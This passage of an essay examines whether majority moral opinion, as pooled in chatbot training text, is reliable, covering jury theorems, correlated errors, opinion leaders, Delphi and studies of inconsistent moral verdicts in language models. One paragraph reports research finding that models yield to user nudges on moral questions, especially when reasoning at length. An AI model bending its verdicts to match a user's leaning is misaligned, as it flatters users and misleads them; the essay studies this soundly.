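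Average accuracy does not capture this drawback. Someone who asks three writers separately about a misleading question has a 66% chance of hearing the right answer at least once. She might not recognise it, but she would learn that people disagree and could compare their reasons. Cultures have often needed dissenting minorities to correct them, as Europeans and Americans did over slavery. A chatbot that gives answers in proportion to how common they are in its training text would sometimes give the minority's answer, but its accuracy would be only 0.58. One that always gives the most common answer would reach 0.70 but never give the minority's. A chatbot can reduce this trade-off by describing the disagreement, provided that its training has not already suppressed the minority view.

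Pooling can also make people much too confident. In this example, about 700 of every 1,000 writers agree on favourable and misleading questions alike. As with Goodin and Estlund's 60–40 split, we can't tell from the votes which kind of question it is, so the probability that the majority is right stays at 0.7 however large the crowd is.

### When everybody counts the same evidence

A vote can go wrong even when the voters together have enough evidence to find the right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, point out that evidence held by many people influences many votes, so a majority vote gives it too much weight. They count arguments and intuitions as evidence, so the point is relevant to moral opinion.

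Suppose ten parents have all absorbed the same mistaken argument for reading a child's messages, and each has also noticed something different in their own family that counts against it. The shared argument has a weight of 1, and each private observation has a weight of 0.4. Each parent weighs 1 against 0.4, so all ten vote for the wrong answer. Someone who knew everything the ten parents knew would count the shared argument once, weigh it against ten observations with a total weight of 4, and reach the opposite conclusion.

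Dietrich and Spiekermann find that discussion before the vote usually helps, because it spreads evidence that few people had. But it can backfire when some evidence is much easier to share or understand than the rest. The easy evidence then reaches even more people, and the vote overcounts it further. For example, a slogan about what good parents do spreads faster than a story about one family. The example also gives some support to Hagendorff's argument that language models learn from people's experiences as well as their verdicts. A model that weighed each consideration once could correct the parents' mistake, while one that followed the most common verdict would repeat it.

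### How many independent voices a crowd is worth

We can put a number on how much correlation costs. Suppose that n people each estimate how bad an act is, that their errors all have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

(v/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of N independent estimates has variance v/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices, which is the number of independent opinions that would make the average equally precise:

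N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0, N equals n. When r is 1, everybody makes the same error and N is 1, however large the crowd. For values of r in between, N cannot exceed 1/r.

| People in the crowd | Effective number if r = 0.01 | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

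If the errors in people's judgments have a correlation of only 0.1, which would be hard to notice between any two people, a thousand judgments are about as informative as ten independent ones, and a million more would add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general case in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that dependence can greatly affect the precision of the combined information. The same arithmetic applies to polling several AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

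The ox-guessing competition shows how an unseen shared error enters the calculation. Suppose that individual errors have a standard deviation of 62 pounds, and that at each show something about the animal or the light shifts every guess by the same amount, which varies between shows with a standard deviation of 50 pounds. The correlation between two people's errors is then 50²/(50² + 62²), or about 0.39, and 787 guessers are worth about two and a half independent ones. Nobody could detect this shift from the guesses at a single show, because it does not affect how far apart they are.

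The formula describes the spread of an average, and it can mislead when used to estimate how often a majority is right. In the 70/30 example, the correlation between two people's being right is about 0.14, so the effective number is at most 7.25. Seven independent people with competence 0.58 would have a correct majority 67% of the time, which is close to the true limit of 70% only by coincidence. If everyone were instead always right on 16% of questions and guessed on the other 84%, average competence and correlation would be exactly the same, but a crowd of any size would be right only 58% of the time, no more often than one person. If competence were 0.65 on about 87% of questions and 0.1 on the rest, average competence and correlation would again be the same, but a huge crowd would be right 87% of the time. A majority's accuracy depends on how often the common causes push competence below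 one half, which cannot be determined from the correlation alone.

### Opinion leaders

Some common causes are people. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced a model in which voters sometimes follow an opinion leader, who might be a preacher, a newspaper columnist or, for present purposes, a chatbot. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently with competence p. When the leader is right, the copying helps. When the leader is wrong, only those who judge for themselves can be right, so the expected share of correct votes is (1 − π)p. A large crowd can overrule a mistaken leader only if that share is above one half, which requires

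π < 1 − 1/(2p)

If p, each person's chance of being right when judging independently, is 0.6, the threshold is one sixth. When a smaller share of people copy the opinion leader, a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right even if the leader is wrong. When a larger share do, the crowd is right only when the leader is, so millions of people are no more reliable than the leader alone. If p is 0.51, the threshold drops to just under 2%. A chatbot could therefore settle what the majority thinks without persuading most people, and the opinions it spread could then enter the training text of later models.

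*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) generalises the result to voters of unequal competence who may approve any number of options. Let d be the gap between the average voter's probability of approving the correct option and that of approving any wrong one. As the crowd grows, its probability of choosing the correct option still approaches 1 if π is below d/(d + 1). For a choice between two options with p at 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the threshold is again one sixth. The paper also calculates group sizes that guarantee a given level of reliability even if the leader is always wrong. For two options and a gap of 0.2, guaranteeing 99% reliability takes about 230 voters when nobody copies the leader, about 1,440 when 10% of votes are copies, and about 23,000 when 15% are.

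In this model, a single leader is the worst case, and several leaders do as much damage only if they always agree. Karge and colleagues cite an argument by Goodin and Spiekermann that groups with more leaders judge better. *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) argues that deference to leaders can even improve a majority's judgment under certain conditions. *Are good leaders truly good*, a University of Tokyo discussion paper, concludes that good leaders may be bad for a crowd and bad leaders good. The model above shows how this could happen. If a columnist is right 90% of the time and a fifth of readers copy her, a large crowd with competence 0.6 is right 90% of the time. If she were so unreliable that everyone ignored her, the same crowd would almost always be right.

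### How much correlation a crowd can tolerate

Optimists reply that correlation need not make pooling unreliable, and some theorems support them. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) extended the result to many other ways of pooling votes and estimates, and stated exact conditions for it.

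For a yes/no question, Pivato's theorem requires that each person's chance of being right exceed one half by some fixed margin, and that the average covariance between different people's errors shrink towards zero as the group grows. Pivato uses the same kind of variance formula as Hawthorne to show that, under these conditions, the group's average vote settles near its expected value, which is on the correct side. Negative covariance does no harm, and Pivato suggests encouraging it by exposing people to opposing opinions. Ladha used a similar argument to defend freedom of speech.

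The covariance condition is easy to meet when people influence only those around them. Pivato shows that if people's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts, the condition holds if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. A few people can have enormous followings as long as the average stays low. Hawthorne's voters, each correlated with only eighteen others, are a simple case. If moral errors spread only through conversation between friends, the optimists would be right not to worry much.

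A culture's influence does not weaken in this way. For any two writers who share an upbringing, the covariance between their being right is the variance of competence across questions. In the 70/30 example it is 0.0336, whether the culture has a thousand people or a billion. It is zero only if competence is the same on every question. Holding the culture's influences fixed instead would make the covariance zero, but then each writer is more likely to be wrong than right on a misleading question, and Pivato's other condition fails. The theorem therefore does not escape Dietrich and Spiekermann's dilemma. To rely on it, optimists would have to show that no cause reaches a fixed share of the writers and misleads them. That seems very unlikely for the moral opinion of one culture, particularly if people also adjust what they publish to suit their neighbours.

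Pooling several cultures is more promising. Suppose a text has equal numbers of writers from eleven cultures, and each culture is misled on 30% of questions independently of the others. Each culture then acts like one voter with competence 0.7, and a huge crowd is right 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a crowd from a single culture. Real cultures are less independent, since they have inherited some of the same scriptures, and all people may share certain biases, such as favouring their own group. The writers would also have to be spread fairly evenly. If one culture supplied more than half the text, its answer would always win, and the crowd's accuracy would fall back to 70%.

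## Whether majority moral opinion can be correct and consistent

Optimists and sceptics about pooled moral testimony disagree about how often the majority is right. Other critics object to relying on average moral opinion at all, however large and varied the group. Some argue that moral questions have no correct answer for opinions to converge on, as a crowd's guesses can converge on the true weight of an ox. Others argue that a majority's answers to several questions can contradict one another even when each member's answers are consistent.

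### The Delphi experiment

The argument about the ox arose over Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed a description of an act and received a short verdict. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. Its developers had trained a language model on 1.75 million human moral judgments, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Most of the judgments came from educated Americans doing paid piecework online. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi agreed with the human label on 92.8% of examples kept out of its training, while general-purpose language models agreed on 60% to 80%.

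Delphi is close to a pure case of pooled moral testimony, because its developers trained it to predict what the people who supplied the judgments would say. Visitors soon found strange verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful.

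Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that treating moral judgments like guesses at an ox's weight is a category error. Averaging the guesses at the livestock show made sense because an ox has a single weight that anyone can check, but in their view morality has no such answer. The average moral judgment often just reflects the majority view or the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those prejudices. Americans once widely accepted justifications of slavery. Societies abandon such views through debate and dissent, and a machine that issues verdicts offers no way to take part in either.

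The comparison with the ox combines two claims, that moral questions have no correct answers and that nobody can check the answers people give. Only the first would make jury theorems inapplicable. A jury's verdict can be correct even if no further evidence ever confirms it. The difficulty of checking still matters because it prevents us from directly measuring people's competence on moral questions, whereas weighing the ox showed how good the guessers were.

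The examples are also hard to reconcile with the idea that there are no correct answers. If a majority was mistaken to accept slavery, something other than majority opinion made it a mistake. Talat and colleagues could reply that moral views are justified through debate, and that there are no moral facts to discover. But some views would then survive debate better than others, and we could still ask whether large groups tend to hold those views.

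In the published version, Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi predicts people's moral judgments and does not prescribe a moral truth. They released the judgments without endorsing them, and they write that Delphi is certainly not ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the patterns in people's morality by collecting their judgments about many cases. Rawls later added that general principles must also be able to correct common judgments, a procedure he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi has only the judgments, without the principles to correct them, and so will reproduce prejudices shared by the people who made them.

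The researchers also measured some of those prejudices. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned people who were poor, homeless or lower-class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. The charge that averages reproduce the status quo is therefore only partly true, because people's moral testimony includes complaints about how things are, and a pooled verdict can reflect those complaints once enough people make them.

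It is also hard to defend a chatbot by saying that it only predicts opinion. Talat and colleagues point out that a survey can report disagreement, while a system that answers "it's wrong" has taken a side, whatever its developers intended. The woman who asks about her son's messages will treat the reply as advice.

### What the majority would be right about

Jury theorems need a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Goodin and Spiekermann suggest three views of morality that would supply one, and Schamberger (2021) examines each of them in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*. What we can learn from a pooled verdict depends on which view is true.

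According to moral realism, there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes or wants. If discriminating against women is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everybody approves of it. A majority's verdict would then be evidence of a moral fact, as long as people are better than chance at recognising such facts. Schamberger doubts that they are, because democracies so often reach opposite decisions.

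According to moral conventionalism, communities create moral norms, and an act is wrong if the prevailing norms of the community condemn it. The majority's verdict would then be evidence of what those norms are. People are probably much better at judging this, since most adults know what their neighbours expect of a parent. But norms differ between communities, so if the training text mixes the opinions of parents in Denmark and Pakistan, the most common answer may describe the norms of only one country or of neither.

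According to moral majoritarianism, people have different values, and the correct decision for a community is the one that is correct from the majority's point of view. The majority's verdict would then work like an opinion poll. In one version, which Schamberger attributes to Nicholas Miller and to List and Spiekermann, each person tries to judge which answer her own values support, and the vote shows which answer most people's values support.

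This version requires people on each side to be about equally good at recognising what their own values imply. Suppose the values of 60% of people support letting parents read a teenager's messages, and the values of the other 40% oppose it. If everyone has a 0.6 chance of recognising what their values imply, the expected vote in favour is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a large independent crowd gives the right result. If the opponents have a 0.9 chance because they have thought harder about privacy, the expected vote in favour falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, and the crowd votes for the minority's position.

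Schamberger argues that jury theorems fare no better under conventionalism or majoritarianism than under realism, because we cannot expect voters to be both competent and sincere. He has legislators in mind, some of whom vote for what the community's values recommend and some for what the polls show, while others follow their conscience, their party or their idea of the national interest. A legislator who votes her conscience is not trying to identify the prevailing norms, so we have no reason to expect her to identify them more reliably than chance. A legislator who knows the norms may vote with his party instead.

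Writers have mixed motives too. On a parenting forum, one person may repeat what her church teaches, another may say what he feels, and a third may say what will win approval. But this is a less serious problem for writers than for legislators. If a community's norms consist largely of what its members believe, then ordinary people who write sincerely will often report those norms without trying to. And if under majoritarianism each person should judge from her own point of view, someone who writes what her conscience tells her is doing what the theorem requires.

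Both views make the pooled verdict easier to trust by lowering the standard for a correct answer. Schamberger observes that they leave little room to criticise the majority, and this further problem is harder to avoid. A reformer can complain that a law no longer reflects the community's norms, but she cannot say that the norms themselves are wrong. If most people in a slaveholding society approved of slavery, then on these views a model that reported their opinion accurately would be giving the correct answer.

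### How consistent people can form an inconsistent majority

Even if every moral question has a correct answer, a majority may give answers that cannot all be correct. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, illustrates this with three people who vote on p, on q, and on "p and q". Let p be the claim that a teenager has a right to keep his messages private, and q the claim that a right to privacy outweighs ordinary worry. Suppose it is wrong for a parent to read the messages out of ordinary worry if, and only if, both claims are true.

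| | Teenagers have a right to private messages | A right to privacy outweighs ordinary worry | So reading them out of ordinary worry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent. Anna thinks that teenagers have a right to privacy but that worry can override it. Carla thinks that worry can't override a right to privacy but that teenagers don't have one. The majority accepts that teenagers have the right and that worry can't override it, but rejects the conclusion that follows from these two claims.

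The problem persists in large groups of competent people. Suppose both claims are true, and each person has a 0.6 probability of judging each claim correctly, independently of how she judges the other. She accepts the conclusion only if she accepts both claims, so she accepts it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Of a thousand such people, about 600 accept each claim but only about 360 accept the conclusion, so the majority is right about both claims and wrong about the conclusion. For most people to accept the conclusion, the probability of judging each claim correctly would have to exceed about 0.71 (the square root of one half), or about 0.79 if there were three claims. People who are better than chance on each claim can therefore be worse than chance on the conclusion, which is usually what someone asks a chatbot for.

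### Three ways to defer to a majority

Pettit asks when a person should give up a belief because most others disagree. He assumes that the others are as intelligent, informed and impartial as she is, and that everyone reached a view without deferring to anyone else. If she remembers a car driving through a red light and most other witnesses say the light was green, she should probably accept that she was mistaken. But if she believes that abortion is a grave wrong and learns that most of the others disagree, it seems servile to change her mind for that reason alone.

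According to Pettit, the difference is how much else depends on the belief. She can change her mind about the traffic light and leave nearly all her other beliefs alone, but her belief about abortion is tied to others about what a fetus is, what makes killing wrong and what a woman may decide about her own body. He considers three ways she might defer and finds a fault in each.

In local revision, she changes only the disputed belief. She now accepts that abortion is not a grave wrong, but still holds the beliefs that led her to think it was. Pettit compares the result to double vision.

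In global revision, she adopts the majority's view on every question where it differs from hers, then makes any other changes this requires. But the majority's views may be inconsistent with one another. Someone who deferred to the majority of Anna, Ben and Carla on all three questions would believe both claims and deny the conclusion.

In local-to-global revision, a person defers to the majority on whichever question comes up first, then adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Her beliefs stay consistent, but they depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a father denies that teenagers have a right to private messages, denies that privacy outweighs worry, and sees nothing wrong with reading the messages. If he first learns that most people think teenagers have the right, he accepts it but still thinks worry outweighs it. If he first learns that most people think privacy outweighs worry, he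 accepts that but still denies that teenagers have the right. He has consulted the same people in both cases, and nothing about the issue explains why he should end up with one set of beliefs rather than the other.

Pettit thinks deferring only to large majorities is more promising. Suppose the father defers only when at least 70% of people disagree with him, and 70% accept each claim about privacy. The two groups add up to 140%, so at least 40% of people must accept both claims and therefore the conclusion. At most 60% can reject it, which is too few to make him defer, so he can consistently accept both claims and the conclusion. If the threshold and the support for each claim were both 60%, the overlap could be as small as 20%. Up to 80% of people could then reject the conclusion, and he would have to reject it while accepting both claims.

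For two claims and a conclusion, any threshold above two thirds guarantees consistency. Among Anna, Ben and Carla, each verdict has exactly two thirds support, so none would pass. By the same arithmetic, the threshold must be above 75% for three supporting claims and above 90% for nine. Moral beliefs can have many more connections than that, so a rule that guaranteed consistency across all of them would let the father defer only where people are almost unanimous, and he would have to use his own judgment on everything else. A system that only pooled other people's opinions would have no judgment of its own to use there, and could only report that people disagree.

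Someone who treats votes as evidence can also avoid contradiction by thinking each claim about privacy 60% likely and their combination 36% likely. Pettit's set-up excludes this option by requiring yes-or-no answers. His argument is therefore strongest against someone who turns each majority into a yes or no and then reasons from the results. It doesn't show that majorities carry no information about deeply connected beliefs.

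### Questioning a model claim by claim

People usually ask a chatbot moral questions one at a time, in separate conversations. A model that gave the most common verdict each time would in effect follow the global strategy. It could give three parents one answer each that conflict when combined: that teenagers have a right to private messages, that this right outweighs ordinary worry, and that reading the messages out of ordinary worry is fine. A model that kept its answers consistent within a conversation would resemble the father who defers on one question first, so its conclusion could depend on which question the user asked first.

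Models may also be prone to the all-or-nothing answers that cause this inconsistency. Van Duijn and colleagues describe attempts to repeat the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Larger models agreed with people's overall preferences but expressed them almost without exception, whereas people's answers were mixed. A model that turns a 60–40 split into a firm yes loses the information that would have kept its answers consistent with one another.

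Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in language models' moral answers. They wrote four moral scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia whose husband has died, and presented each in three wordings for each of three ethical traditions. They gave the 36 prompts to three small open models. They used software and human annotators to translate the replies into logical statements and check whether replies to different wordings conflicted. For the dementia scenario with duty-based wordings, 78% of the pairs of replies conflicted. Averaged over all four scenarios, the figure was about a quarter for duty-based wordings and about a fifth for utilitarian ones. Several combinations of model and scenario produced no conflicts.

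These rates are rough. The 78% is seven pairs out of nine, and some of the conflicts are debatable. For example, the rightness of the lie depended on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in another. Many people would regard these as the same view. The wordings also emphasised opposite considerations, so some of the variation may be a reasonable response to the prompt.

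A much larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), measured whether verdicts stay the same when the facts do. The study used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. Another model rewrote each post in several ways, and four models gave a verdict on every version. Trivial edits, such as different weather in the story, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the models answered the same question twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

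The form of the request mattered even more. The researchers tried three formats, which varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict. In 35.2% of cases, the verdict changed in at least one format. When they submitted only the story, without an instruction to choose a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Models that reason at length before answering were no more consistent.

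The number of people who hold an opinion does not depend on whether a story says "I" or "he", so verdicts that change with the wording cannot be a fixed count of moral opinion. A first-person confession may resemble different parts of the training text from a third-person summary, so that rewording a question in effect puts it to a different jury. Verdicts changed under only 8.9% of the rewrites when the model had originally blamed the other person, compared with 54% when it had blamed nobody. They were also more likely to change when the same model had already given varying answers to the original post. That fits the idea that verdicts are fairly stable in clear cases but not in contested ones. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be steadier.

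Users can also sway a model's verdicts. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compared nudges towards the correct answer with nudges away from it. On factual questions, models yielded more readily to the helpful nudges, scoring 1.58 on a scale where 1 means no difference. On moral questions they scored 1.04. The result was similar on items where at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, so it did not arise only from hard cases. When nudges appealed to moral authority, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave way 10% of the time at baseline, 32% with a sentence or two of reasoning and 56% when it reasoned at length. A user who already leans one way is therefore likely to get a verdict that leans the same way, whichever view most of the training text supports.

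### Whether a model can revise for coherence

Pettit remarks that majorities are not persons and do not respond to the demands of consistency. Nobody in a vote is responsible for noticing that the results conflict. But a single model produces all its answers and can compare them. A user can point out that two replies conflict, and a developer can train the model to check for conflicts before it answers. This is the most promising reply to Pettit in defense of pooled testimony, because a model could start from common opinion and then correct it.

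Jiang and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Delphi-Hybrid. It collects Delphi's verdicts on an act, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, and applies ten general moral rules, such as a rule against killing. It marks which of the resulting judgments are logically incompatible. A standard algorithm then finds the judgments that best satisfy these constraints and discards the rest. For "mass genocide for greater good", the verdict on the fragment "achieve a greater good" was positive, but the other judgments outweighed it and the final answer was negative.

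Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions that visitors had submitted to the website, but 2 points less accurate on the original collection of judgments. We should expect a small loss in agreement with people's verdicts on ordinary cases if the system sometimes overrules common opinion. Its corrections come partly from the ten rules, which are taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert and not from the crowd. Any improvement on common opinion therefore depends partly on the choice of rules, and a poor choice would make the system worse.

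Consistency alone is a weak guide to whether a correction is good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical perspective and then compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the winning arguments.

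Training made the model's verdicts more stable but no more accurate. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But in 44% of everyday conflicts, barely down from 45.3%, it sided with each party when that party told the story. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training rewarded persuasive argument and did not ask the model to reconcile its beliefs across questions, so the experiment leaves open whether training that did would work better.

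The votes also don't determine how to reconcile the beliefs. The majority views of Anna, Ben and Carla would become consistent if the group denied that teenagers have a right to private messages, denied that such a right outweighs ordinary worry, or accepted that it is wrong to read the messages. Each option overrules a two-to-one majority. A model that picks the third has to do so because the reasons for the first two claims are better than the reasons for rejecting the conclusion, and it can be wrong about that.

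## Whether people are right more often than not on moral questions

If moral questions have correct answers, and we ignore the contradictions that majorities can fall into, whether to trust pooled testimony depends first on how often individuals are right. A large crowd magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. Optimists find it hard to believe that people could do worse than guessing at something they practise every day. Critics usually cite slavery, which was widely accepted for centuries, as a counterexample.

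### Moral intuition and a coin toss

Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, imagines two people who each want to do the right thing and are deciding whether to perform some act. Jeb considers the facts, asks himself whether the act seems right or wrong, and follows his intuition. Matt tosses a coin. Killoren asks whether we have any good reason to think Jeb's method is no better than Matt's.

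Being right more often than not is a low standard. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, nobody can know that the next toss will be heads, but it still makes sense to bet on it. Condorcet's theorem sets the same standard for voters on a yes/no question, though if each voter is right 50.1% of the time, it would take about 1.35 million independent voters for the majority to be right 99% of the time.

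Some critics distrust moral intuitions because of what causes them. Brain-imaging research suggests that strong emotions produce some of these intuitions, and natural selection presumably favoured those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Killoren replies that an emotional reaction might indicate wrongness without causing it, as a thermometer can indicate the temperature without heating anything. The evolutionary story may remove a reason to trust our intuitions, but he does not think it shows that they are no more reliable than a coin toss.

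Killoren takes disagreement more seriously and considers the following argument. If intuition is more reliable than a coin flip, then some of my intuitions are evidence. Other people's intuitions are equally good evidence unless I have a reason to discount them, and I have none if those people are my epistemic peers, meaning that they judge such matters as well as I do. But most of my peers and betters, counting everyone who has ever lived, found slavery of the kind practised in the American South permissible, so I should think that it probably was. Killoren must either reject a premise or give up on intuition, because he finds this conclusion unacceptable.

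He has doubts about the last premise. Slavery may have seemed wrong to most people even in societies that practised it for profit. He also suggests that the population has grown so much since 1800 that opponents of slavery might now outnumber all its past supporters. That seems unlikely, since demographers usually estimate that fewer than one in five people who have ever lived were born after 1800.

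His main reply is that the way we come across other people's intuitions can make them worthless as evidence. A watchmaker's watch reads 11:56. A psychologist guesses the time, searches through tens of thousands of watches by equally good makers until he finds one that matches his guess, and shows it to her. It reads 11:50. She should trust her own watch, because he chose the other one only because it matched his guess. Killoren calls such an encounter "rigged". Similarly, if someone searches a crowd of ten thousand for ten people who think slavery is fine, and finds them, we learn only that at most 99.9% of the crowd oppose it.

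Killoren then extends the idea to whole populations. A disease kills everyone in Lisa's tribe who finds slavery permissible, and another kills everyone in a second tribe who finds it wrong. When Lisa meets the second tribe's survivors, they all find slavery permissible, but they would have been just as unanimous if only 1% of the tribe had held that view before the disease. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that slavery is permissible. Lisa has no such reason to discount her own intuition, because she did not learn of it by meeting survivors. Killoren suggests that culture and natural selection may have filtered moral intuitions in real populations in a similar way.

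Killoren accepts the odd consequence that a member of the other tribe could dismiss Lisa's opinion on the same grounds. He protects a person's own intuition by denying that the number of people who disagree is good evidence. More importantly for pooled testimony, the number who agree with the dominant view is also poor evidence if the culture weeds out dissent. So even if Jeb can trust his own intuition, it doesn't follow that he could trust a count of everybody else's.

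### How prejudice can make people worse than a coin

Goodin and Spiekermann write that it is hard to see how people in general could be worse than random. Schamberger replies with a point from Estlund, who warned that voters might be "dumber than a coin flip". A person who knows nothing about a question will guess, and will be right about half the time. To do worse, he needs a false belief that repeatedly leads him to the wrong answer, such as racism or sexism. Because political convictions are connected, a single prejudice can also lead to many wrong answers. A man who thinks women are childish is likely to be wrong about whether they should vote, sign contracts, keep their own wages or have custody of their children.

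A small prejudiced minority can be enough to make a crowd's majority wrong. Suppose that people without a certain prejudice are right 60% of the time about some question, and people with it are always wrong. Average competence falls below one half as soon as more than a sixth of the crowd has the prejudice. The threshold was also a sixth when people copied a mistaken opinion leader, because wrong answers affect the count in the same way whether they come from a leader or from a shared prejudice.

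Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice lowers competence, but they hope that giving every adult a vote dilutes prejudice by making the electorate more diverse. Schamberger replies that this works only if roughly equal numbers of people are biased in opposite directions, which we would have to check case by case.

### Why large electorates disagree

Schamberger also offers a general argument that we cannot combine moral realism with confidence in majorities. It goes in five steps.

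1. If moral realism is true, the moral facts do not change from year to year or differ from country to country.
2. If voters are more likely to be right than wrong, judge independently and vote sincerely, a large electorate or parliament will almost always choose the right answer.
3. Large democracies should therefore nearly always agree with one another and with their own past decisions.
4. They do not. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion within each country keeps changing.
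5. So at least one of the conditions in the second step fails.

Perhaps democracies are still young and will converge in time. Same-sex marriage is the best example, since the number of countries that allow it was growing when Schamberger wrote, and no parliament had repealed its own legalisation. He answers that it is a special case, because in most countries policy on taxes, welfare and market regulation swings back and forth as governments change. Convergence would not prove correctness either. In the 2010s many Western states converged on restricting immigration and asylum, which he thinks most political philosophers would call a decline. That example assumes the philosophers are right, but the general point holds without it, because countries can converge through imitation or a shared fear.

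Schamberger agrees that the right policy depends on circumstances. Higher public spending could be right for a rich country in a slump and wrong for one deep in debt, and a reform that succeeds in one place could provoke a violent backlash in another. But he doubts that circumstances explain most of the disagreement. He imagines British and American legislators swapping seats and settling in their new countries for good, with their families. He expects that the British would raise American spending on health care and shorten prison sentences, while the Americans would pull Britain the other way. If so, the differences between the two countries' laws come largely from the people who make them. This is only a thought experiment, but few people who know both countries would doubt his prediction.

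He concludes that some condition fails, though he allows that it may not be competence. A failure of independence would produce the same pattern even if people were usually right. Take two countries like the one in the 70/30 example, where common causes mislead most people on three questions in ten. If the questions that mislead one country are independent of those that mislead the other, their majorities will disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions, although each citizen is right 58% of the time. Disagreement between countries therefore doesn't show that people are worse than chance on average, but it does show that one large majority is wrong on each disputed question, provided that the question and the relevant circumstances are the same. In the country that is wrong, most people's upbringing and influences must have made them more likely to be wrong than right on that question.

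### Wrongs that everyone suffers and wrongs that pay

Asking which kinds of moral question people are good at is therefore more useful than asking whether they are good at morality overall. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher whom Killoren discusses, imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree completely about abortion but agree on countless other things, including that slavery is abhorrent, that lying is usually wrong and that nobody should hurt others for amusement. Anybody can be the victim of a liar or a thief, so nearly everybody has a reason to condemn lying and theft. But some moral errors benefit a dominant group, whose views are often heard more than other people's.

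Slavery in the United States in 1860 was an error of this second kind. Nearly four million people were enslaved. Abraham Lincoln won that year's presidential election with about 40% of the vote, on a platform that opposed spreading slavery to new territories but left it alone in the states that already had it. The same year, a Georgia publisher released *Cotton Is King, and Pro-Slavery Arguments*, some 900 pages of essays by ministers, politicians and others. Abolitionists also published a great deal, but mostly in the North, and most Southern states had at some point restricted teaching enslaved people to read. In South Carolina, 57% of the population was enslaved. Most people there may well have opposed slavery, but a count of what the state's residents published would have heavily favoured it.

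The defenders of slavery did not lack information. As Killoren points out, people in a slave society knew that slaves married and spoke English, and a slave-owner had personally seen cruelties that we can only imagine. Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, adds that false beliefs about the mental capacities of women and ethnic minorities often arise to rationalise a sense that these groups don't deserve equal treatment. This weakens Hagendorff's argument that a model judges well because it has absorbed so many cases, since slave-owners also knew many cases but had a strong interest in interpreting them in one way.

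Two Swiss votes on women's suffrage show how quickly a majority can change its mind on a moral question. In February 1959 Swiss men, then the only citizens who could vote nationally, decided by about two to one against giving women the vote. In 1971 they voted in favour by almost the same proportion, and many of the same men must have voted both times. If the right answer was the same in both years, one of those large majorities was wrong, and hardly anyone now doubts that it was the one in 1959. If the 1959 voters had been independent and each right 51% of the time, their margin of about 331,000 votes would have put the odds that the majority was right at more than 10^5,000 to 1.

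People's judgments about whether adults may read a teenager's messages are less reliable than their judgments about theft, but more reliable than judgments about slavery were when most people accepted it. Adults were once teenagers, which should help them see both sides. But adults also write most of the published writing on the subject, and it suits them to conclude that reading the messages is permissible.

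### Models that know only old text

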